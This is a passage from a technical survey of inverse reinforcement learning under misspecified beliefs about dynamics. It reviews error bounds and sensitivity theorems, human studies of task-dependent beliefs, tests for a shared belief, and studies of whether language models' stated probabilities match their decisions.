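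|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ γ |Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)| + policy term

The policy term is positive only for actions that the person never takes but the observer wrongly thinks they take. The other term is the size of the error derived above, with P in place of Bᵢ and P̂ in place of T.

In the setting of Metelli and colleagues, more samples bring P̂ closer to P, so the error eventually vanishes, but more samples do not bring a compromise belief closer to Bᵢ. The theorem also guarantees only that a nearby reward exists among those that fit. An algorithm may select a different one, which is the same gap that the function *h* leaves.

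The paper also studies what happens when somebody optimises the estimated reward in another environment. Lemma 4.1 shows that an error matters in proportion to how often the best policies, under either the true or the estimated reward, visit the state and action concerned, so an error about an action that neither policy would take is harmless. But this part of the analysis assumes that every reward that explains the behaviour in the first environment also explains the best behaviour in the second. Metelli and colleagues consider the assumption unavoidable in their setting, since perfect choices reveal only how the person ranks the actions.

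*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to several agents acting together. Its bound on the reward error is looser because it sums the absolute values |V(s′) [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)]| over next states. If the transition probabilities differ by a total of 0.1, the bound can rise from 0.45 when values run from 0 to 10 to about 9.5 when they run from 100 to 110, even though adding 100 to every value doesn't change the error.

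### Arbitrarily small mistakes about the dynamics

So far the error has been proportional to the difference between beliefs, but other results appear to contradict this. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked when an observer with a wrong model of behaviour will still infer a reward that has the right optimal policies. Their rewards r(s, a, s′) can also depend on the next state. Theorem 3.7 applies to any model in which rewards affect behaviour only through each action's expected reward, including softmax choice and perfect optimisation. It shows that if the observer's transition probabilities differ at all from those the person plans with, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies.

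This result requires the optimal policies to be exactly the same, and Skalse and Abate expected similar dynamics to lead to similar optimal policies. Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), found that this is not guaranteed. It measures errors with a distance called STARC, which ignores potential shaping and changes of scale. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. Theorem 5 shows that no limit below 0.5 on the distance between the true and inferred rewards can hold in general, however close the two sets of transition probabilities are.

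They illustrate the mechanism with a grid whose edges wrap around. The person thinks the grid is slippery, so a move to the right is equally likely to end directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The observer thinks moves always go in the intended direction. One reward pays 1 for any movement to the right. Another could pay −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages to 1. With matching payments for the other directions, a person who believes the grid is slippery behaves identically under both rewards. Under the observer's dynamics, where diagonal moves never happen, one reward favours going right and the other favours going left.

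The two sets of dynamics differ greatly in this example, but the theorem also covers small differences. Suppose the person thinks only 2% of moves slip. To average 1, the second reward must be 99 for a diagonal move, because 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 99 = 1. The smaller the disagreement about the dynamics, the more extreme the reward has to be. The theorem doesn't limit the size of rewards, so an extreme enough one always exists.

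Rewards of the form r(s, a) cannot give extra reward for a diagonal slip, but the shaping function *h* can have the same effect. The term γ Σ (T − P) h grows without limit as *h* grows, even if T and P are nearly equal. The only exceptions are the family of beliefs T described earlier, which no reward r(s, a) could distinguish from P.

A wrong discount factor causes the same problem (Theorem 4). Suppose the person discounts by 0.90 and the observer by 0.91. Adding 0.90*x* to the reward for entering a state and subtracting *x* on leaving it does not affect the person's behaviour, but it leaves a net −0.01*x* in the observer's calculation, where *x* can be any number. A wrong noise level does no harm by this measure if the dynamics are right, because it only rescales the reward.

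In Theorem 3, Skalse and Abate consider small errors in the observed policy itself. If X is worth 0.01 more than Y, someone with a believed gap of 0.8 presses left 50.2% of the time. If Y is worth 0.01 more, they press left 49.8% of the time, so opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour. Requiring the reward to have a minimum overall size does not help, because potential shaping can make it that large without affecting any choice.

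### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan) proves one negative and one positive result about whether a small error in the model of a person leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. The negative result (Theorem 2) assumes continuous actions and a finite set of demonstrations. For any assumed model of the person, some true policy is arbitrarily close to the model and makes each recorded action the most likely one, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two possible parameter settings.

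Their example has one parameter, θ, and one recorded action, both between 0 and 1. The reward is higher for actions near 1 when θ is large and for actions near 0 when θ is small. The observer sees the action 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But the true θ is close to 0, and the person is far more likely than the model predicts to choose actions in a tiny interval around the recorded one. The interval is so narrow that the person's policy hardly differs from the model overall. Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the observer happens to record.

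The good case (Theorem 3) needs two assumptions. A single reward must fit the data best, and the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere with at least some strength *c* > 0. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the model's. Corollary 4 covers a false dynamics belief. If Δ is the largest summed difference between the person's belief and the assumed one over all states and actions, and rewards lie between −R and R, the divergence is at most

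2 |A| R Δ / (1 − γ)²

Together, the two results bound the squared reward error by a multiple of Δ. This bound is loose for small Δ, because the divergence between two softmax policies shrinks with the square of the difference in their long-run values. The reward error itself then shrinks in proportion to Δ, which matches the formula at the start of this section.

The constants in the corollary's bound are large. With four actions, R = 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, the bound on the divergence is 80. But two softmax policies in such a problem can never diverge by more than about 21, so the bound is informative only when Δ is below about 0.027.

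The constant *c* matters even more, because it measures how strongly choices respond to the reward. In the two-button task with X worth 2 more than Y, the curvature is 0.09 if the believed gap is 0.8, so 2/c is at least 22. If the gap is 0.1, the curvature is 0.0025 and 2/c is at least 800. If rewards can vary freely, potential shaping changes the parameters without changing any choice, so *c* would have to be zero and the theorem does not apply. Strong concavity can also fail for simple rewards. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

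Their experiments cover only the favourable case, where the unknown part of the reward is a single number. In the grids, it is the reward for reaching the goal, which is actually 3 and which the observer assumes is between 1 and 4. In Lunar Lander, it is the horizontal position of the landing pad. A false belief can shift the observer's estimate of this number, but the observer cannot mistake the belief's effects for a preference for particular actions.

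One of the Lunar Lander tests used data from ten people, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways. A network learned to imitate their pooled play. The researchers then gave the observer models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitated play in different proportions. The closer the model was to the imitated play, the more accurately the observer inferred the position of the landing pad. This is encouraging evidence that better models of people lead to more accurate reward inferences, though the models differed in their mixture of play and not in an explicit belief about the game's dynamics.

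### Why the results differ

The formulas explain most of the apparent conflict. The error in a reward is a difference in beliefs multiplied by either the person's values Vᵢ or the undetermined function *h*. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards and assume that the data determine them, so a small difference in beliefs gives a small error. Skalse and Abate do neither, so Vᵢ or *h* can be large enough to keep the error large however small the difference in beliefs is.

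Hong and colleagues also measure errors differently from Skalse and Abate, using the ordinary distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny for two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders, or huge for two that agree completely. In the button example, an error of 0.8 reversed the machine's choice because only 0.2 was at stake, but it would have been harmless with 5 at stake. The STARC distance accounts for the stakes by rescaling rewards before comparing them. Hong and colleagues say they don't measure performance instead because some environments greatly amplify small disagreements between rewards, so the loss in performance can't be bounded without knowing where the reward will be used.

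Skalse and Abate also object that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when strong concavity holds. They acknowledge that their own definition considers the worst case, so one contrived pair of rewards is enough to violate it. Restricting the possible rewards could exclude such pairs, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction.

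The favourable results apply to an observer with a compromise belief if the rewards combine a few known features with bounded weights and choices respond clearly to each weight. If the reward for each state and action can vary independently, the pessimistic results apply, and even an almost correct compromise belief guarantees very little about the inferred rewards.

### Inexact models and imperfect experts

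*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that infers rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of recorded episodes. The learner cannot observe the true state and has to estimate it with an imperfect model of the environment. The paper's upper bound on the reward error has three parts. The first vanishes as people make more comparisons, the second depends on how inaccurate the model is, and the third comes from a technical correction that keeps the estimate stable. If the model stays fixed, the second part remains no matter how many comparisons people make.

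A wrong model introduces a new mistake about the hidden state at every step, and these mistakes could build up. Theorem 4.1 shows that they level off if the environment forgets its past quickly enough. The condition is

α = (1 − κ₁)(4 − 3κ₂) < 1

where κ₁ measures how much the next-state probabilities from different states overlap, and κ₂ measures the same for the observations that different states produce. Both lie between 0 and 1. With κ₁ = 0.8 and κ₂ = 0.5, α is 0.5, and the limit on the total mistake never exceeds 1/(1 − α) = 2 times the limit for a single step. In an environment where each state has its own distinct future, κ₁ is close to 0, α is at least about 1, and the guarantee disappears. The mistaken model in this work belongs to the learner, and the people who compare episodes have no false beliefs about the dynamics.

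*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a person who pursues one reward under several known dynamics. If the person acts optimally apart from a known level of noise, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* after *n* rounds of demonstrations. If the person does worse than this model predicts, for instance because the observer assumed the wrong noise level, the guarantee includes an extra term proportional to the shortfall. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a similar term for imperfect experts.

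Such a term covers false beliefs in principle, since they make people perform worse than they could, but it can be too large to be useful. The person who values X at 2 more than Y, and does not know that somebody has rewired the buttons, presses left 83% of the time and gets X in about 23% of trials. Someone equally noisy who understands the buttons gets X in about 77%. The false belief therefore lowers the average reward per trial by about 1.06, while the difference between always pressing the correct button and always pressing the wrong one is only 1.6.

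None of these papers tests a shared belief across tasks. Each either compares one assumed model with one true model or varies the dynamics while keeping the reward fixed. Reddy and colleagues did fit one belief to many tasks, but they measured reward errors only for simulated users whose belief never changed. The figures for one unusual task among ten are therefore calculated limits, and no experiment has yet measured how close real errors come to them.

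## Why beliefs may differ between tasks, and how to test for it

The error in the inferred rewards depends on how much a person's beliefs vary between tasks. People learn from what they see happen, and they may bring different knowledge to different goals. An observer who knows the rewards in several tasks can test whether beliefs vary between them. If the test finds variation, the observer can still pool the tasks by assuming that the beliefs are similar rather than identical.

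### Learning between tasks

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* describes an experiment in which ten people steered a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam. They had to reach four goals on a table while software pulled the arm to one side. Each person made three attempts of about a minute alone and three with a robot that tried to teach them. The robot gave its own movements and the person's equal weight, and at first it exaggerated the pull so that the person would learn about it faster.

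With teaching, people's commands were closer to optimal for the arm's real dynamics (p = 0.001), so a few minutes of different experience were enough to change how they steered. But they did not report understanding the arm's physics any better (p = 0.30), which suggests that asking people whether their beliefs have changed is unreliable. The study could not measure beliefs directly, and some of the improvement may have come from better habits.

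If someone learns steadily over ten tasks, a single fitted belief will describe the middle of the series and misinterpret both ends.

### Simplified models that depend on the goal

A belief can also change without any learning. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a simplified version of the environment that suits their current goal. In this model a person knows many separate effects, such as being blocked by a particular obstacle, but plans with only a chosen set *c* of them:

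B(s′ | s, a) ∝ Πⱼ φⱼ(s′ | s, a), multiplying over the effects *j* in *c*

Here φⱼ describes one effect. The best set maximizes the real-world value of the resulting plan minus the number of effects in the set. In a maze where each step reduces the plan's value by 1, an obstacle is worth including only if ignoring it would add more than one step.

Ho and colleagues tested this on 161 people, who each steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. They could see the whole maze, so nobody lacked information. Afterwards, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They mostly gave high ratings to obstacles that the model was likely to include and low ratings to the rest (p = 0.000002). In a further experiment, 78 people had to recall which of two obstacles had been in the maze, and the model predicted their accuracy and confidence. It still predicted both after the researchers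 controlled for the answers of people who had seen the same mazes, or followed the same routes, without planning.

The start, goal and obstacles all changed from maze to maze, so the experiments did not compare two goals in the same maze. But if the model is right, a person's belief about the dynamics depends on the reward, which the shared-belief assumption rules out. An observer who watches someone walk only to northern goals may conclude that the person does not know about a wall in the south. Once the goal is in the south, the person will plan around that wall. The tasks with known rewards should therefore include goals in every area that matters for later tasks.

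### Different knowledge for different kinds of task

People's beliefs about physics also seem to depend on the task. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* tested people's intuitions about a ball released from a swinging pendulum. The paths people drew for the ball did not match how they behaved when they had to catch it or choose when to release it. Their catching and releasing both fitted a fairly accurate model of physics with some uncertainty added. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a review, reports a similar difference. The false belief that heavy objects fall faster affects people's predictions about falls they cannot see, but in one experiment it did not affect when they closed their hand on a falling ball.

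Drawing and catching are not strictly two tasks in the sense used here, because the available actions differ. The results are a reason not to learn the belief from a questionnaire or paper test and then use it to interpret actions.

### When one belief is a fair assumption

The pendulum study also supports the assumption, since one model of physics fitted both catching and releasing. Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects’ masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, found that people used what they had inferred about the masses of pucks when they later slid them. The monkeys described earlier had a stable model of their cursor until the researchers changed the rule controlling it.

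The assumption that a person holds the same beliefs in every task is most plausible when the person has already practised, the tasks are similar and the observation period is short. Reddy and colleagues rely on practice. Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks, so they rely on the tasks being similar. Practice tends to correct beliefs as well as stabilise them, so the method is most useful for misconceptions that persist after practice.

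### Predicting one task from another

The most direct test uses known-reward tasks only:

1. Set some of the tasks aside and fit one belief to the rest.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation with this belief and the reward of a task that was set aside. The solution predicts the person's policy there.
3. Compute how probable the recorded choices are under that prediction.
4. Compare the result with two others: the prediction from the true dynamics, and the prediction from a belief fitted to half the choices in the same task and checked on the other half.

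If the person has the same belief in every task, a belief inferred from other tasks should predict their behavior in a given task nearly as well as one inferred from that task. Predicting better than a model that assumes the person believes the true dynamics is weaker evidence, because a compromise between differing beliefs can do that too.

Suppose that in task A, where X is worth 2 more than Y, the person presses left 333 times out of 400, which implies a believed gap of 0.8. In task B, where X is worth 3 more, a gap of 0.8 predicts 92% left presses. But the person presses left only 343 times out of 400, or 86%, which implies a gap of 0.6.

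### Comparing one belief with several

To decide whether such a difference is due to chance, the observer can fit both tasks twice, once with a shared gap and once with separate gaps. The best shared gap is 0.67. Separate gaps always fit at least as well, because they have an extra parameter. If the belief is shared, twice the gain in log-likelihood should exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Here it is 6.2, which is evidence against a shared gap.

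If the choices in each task can determine *d* belief parameters, separate beliefs for *n* tasks add (n − 1)d parameters. In the 49-cell grid, a confusion between commands that is the same in every cell has 12 parameters. Separate beliefs for ten tasks therefore add 108, and twice the gain in log-likelihood has to exceed about 133 to reject a shared belief at the 5% level.

This test needs many tasks if the belief is unrestricted. With up to 48 tasks, the linear equations given earlier have a solution for the next-state probabilities under any choice of value functions that meets the spanning condition. One belief can therefore fit any behaviour in those tasks, as long as the solution contains no negative probabilities. From the 49th task on, a shared belief makes predictions that can fail more generally.

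A test can fail even if the belief has not changed. In task B, the same 343 presses would also occur if the gap were still 0.8 but X were worth 2.25 more to the person instead of 3, or if the noise level were 1.33 instead of 1. The plainly labelled buttons also help to identify the cause. If the log odds between a sure X and a sure Y in task B are 3, as expected, the belief is the more likely cause. If they are 2.25, the cause is the reward or the noise.

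### Changing the order of the tasks

If everybody does task A before task B, the observer cannot tell whether people's beliefs differ between the tasks because they learned something or because the tasks themselves differ. Having some people do task B first separates the two explanations.

| Explanation | Believed gaps when A comes first | Believed gaps when B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| The belief depends on the task | A: 0.8, B: 0.6 | B: 0.6, A: 0.8 |
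| The belief changes with experience | A: 0.8, B: 0.6 | B: 0.8, A: 0.6 |

Someone who has done one task brings that experience to the next, but the same person can do A, then B, then A again. If the gap in A returns to 0.8, learning is unlikely to explain the difference between A and B. In the robot-arm study, too, what people learned in one condition could carry over to the next. The study varied the order between people and gave everyone a familiarisation round between conditions to reset their expectations.

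The observer can run a rougher check on existing records. The observer fits one belief to the first half of the tasks and uses it to predict the second half, then fits another to the odd-numbered tasks and uses it to predict the even-numbered ones. If the order of the tasks was random and the prediction for the second half is clearly worse than the one for the even-numbered tasks, the belief probably changed over time.

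### Testing without known rewards

None of these tests works if every task has an unknown reward that can depend on state and action in any way. As the one-task formula showed, every belief then fits the behavior perfectly, so one shared belief and ten separate ones have the same likelihood. The observer also cannot predict behavior in the tasks set aside, because that requires knowing their rewards as well as the belief.

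Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, make the same point about tests of language models. If an agent's preferences may depend freely on the situation, any behaviour can be explained by assuming that the agent has no beliefs and wants to do what it does. They therefore let preferences depend only on the action and the unknown fact, and show that some tests are then possible without knowing the preferences.

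The same is true here if rewards depend only on outcomes. In the example with a middle button, dividing the log odds of left against middle by the log odds of middle against right gives the ratio of the two believed gaps, whatever X is worth. If the ratio is 1 in most tasks and 0.75 in one, the belief differs in that task. As before, this test can't detect a change that scales both gaps equally.

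For larger problems, the matrix of log odds D has rank at most |S| − 1 if all tasks share one belief. With 25 states, one belief can always fit up to 24 tasks, so detecting a difference in beliefs takes at least 25. Sampling error raises the rank of any estimated matrix, so the observer has to test whether the excess is larger than chance would produce.

### Tests on language models

Language models are convenient subjects because a researcher can ask about the same case many times without earlier answers affecting later ones. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number per case, read as a degree of belief, explains a model's answers to 16 questions. They used nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

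Twelve of the questions were decisions with stated payoffs or thresholds, which makes them close to known-reward tasks. They came in three wordings that should lead to the same choice. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability is above 33%, told that missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not.

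Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two of the wordings and predicted decisions under the third. For the most capable models, the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently.

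The belief also depended on the model's reasoning before the answer. For two models, the researchers generated five pieces of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability several times after each. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An observer who pools answers from separate conversations may therefore be averaging over different beliefs, as could happen with a person who learns between tasks.

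Yamin and colleagues asked four models for both probabilities and diagnoses in four medical settings. In all 16 combinations, the diagnosis contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probability did not. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced prediction error by about 5% on average for the most consistent model, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. When the researchers told the models that a scoring rule would reward accurate probabilities, three of them changed their answers no more than they did when asked the same question again, while Llama changed its answers more.

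These studies concern beliefs about a single yes-or-no fact. The evidence on beliefs about dynamics is mixed. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a model trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits accurately but applied different laws of force in different tasks. But *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracted accurate transition models from reinforcement learning agents using very few goals. That method requires the agents' long-run values, and an observer of people has only their choices.

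### Beliefs around a common centre

Between one shared belief and entirely separate ones, there is a middle course. Let bᵢ be the belief parameters in task *i*, chosen so that they can take any value (log odds of the next states, for example). The model is

bᵢ = b + eᵢ, with each entry of eᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ

The common centre *b* and the spread τ are both unknown. The observer chooses them to make the choices in all the known-reward tasks as probable as possible, averaging over the values that each bᵢ might take:

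maximise Σᵢ log ∫ p(choices in task i | rᵢ, bᵢ) p(bᵢ | b, τ) dbᵢ

For a single parameter, suppose the choices in one task alone give an estimate with standard error σ. The combined estimate for that task is then approximately

w × (the task's own estimate) + (1 − w) × b, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

As τ approaches zero, *w* does too, and every task gets the shared belief. As τ grows large, *w* approaches 1, and each task's belief is inferred from that task alone. A task's unknown reward is then as ambiguous as if the observer had seen only that task.

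In the two-button example, the normal distribution can describe the believed gap directly, as long as it puts little weight on gaps above 1. Suppose the centre is 0.8, the spread is 0.1 and the standard error in each task is 0.07. A task has that standard error after 400 presses if X is worth 2 more than Y. Then *w* is 0.67, and a task whose own choices imply a gap of 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.67. The table shows the effect of adding tasks.

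| Known-reward tasks | Standard error of the centre | Uncertainty about the gap in a new task | Standard error of τ² (true value 0.010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.107 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.017 | 0.101 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.009 | 0.100 | 0.001 |

Variation between tasks multiplies the number of tasks needed to estimate the centre to a given precision by (τ² + σ²)/σ², which is about three. Estimating the spread takes even more tasks. With ten, the data could easily suggest that there is no variation, and it takes about 50 to estimate τ² to within 30%. The uncertainty about a new task never falls below τ, however many tasks are observed.

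That uncertainty carries over to the reward. If the log odds in a new task are 2.4, the centre implies that X is worth 3 more than Y. After ten tasks with known rewards, the 95% range for this difference is about 2.4 to 4.1. An observer who assumed a shared belief would report 2.8 to 3.2, which is much too narrow.

The model also assumes that the deviations are independent of the goals. If people simplify the world to suit each goal, deviations in the known-reward tasks may not resemble those in the tasks of interest. If one task has a very unusual belief, a normal distribution pulls the estimate of that belief too strongly towards the centre. A distribution that allows occasional large deviations handles this better.

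### Sharing part of the belief

Sometimes the observer knows which part of the belief is likely to vary. A pilot may have one belief about the strength of an engine but a different belief about the wind at each landing site. Suppose *d* parameters are common to all tasks and *k* are specific to each. If every reward is known and each task supplies *N* log odds, counting requires

n(N − k) ≥ d

In the 49-cell grid, a model with a separate confusion in every cell has 588 parameters and needs at least four tasks. Adding 12 separate parameters for each task raises the minimum only to five.

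A person may also form beliefs by the same rule in every task, even though the beliefs themselves differ. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the theory of Ho and colleagues. Its simulated driver decides at the start of each drive which objects to consider, based on how useful each object is for planning and on three weights, constant across drives, that describe the driver's tendency to notice ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The driver's belief about the dynamics therefore changes from drive to drive.

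With known rewards and five drives through each of 25 scenes, the method recovered the weights for ice and cones well for 1,000 simulated drivers. It recovered the weight for parked cars less accurately, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers consider parked cars almost regardless of the weight. Banerjee and colleagues also tried to explain one driver's neglect of ice by an unknown reward for driving on it. The driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted policy mostly crossed the first patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers have not yet tested the method on people.

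### Letting the belief drift

The simplest model of a person who is learning has their belief change by a small random amount between tasks, so recent tasks count for more than old ones. These changes limit how precisely the observer can estimate the current belief, however many tasks they observe. If the gap changes by about 0.02 per task and each task measures it with a standard error of 0.07, the estimate of the current gap will always have a standard error of at least about 0.035. If the belief didn't change, four tasks would give the same precision.

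A model of how people learn can do better, because it uses the outcomes they saw. The robot-arm researchers trained a neural network on unassisted practice by 12 other people to predict each change in belief from the latest state, command and result. To make the calculation manageable, they assumed linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, and described the belief with four numbers. They fitted one learning rule to everyone, although people may learn in different ways. They warn that if people have some other bias, such as planning only a few steps ahead, the network will adjust the inferred belief to compensate.
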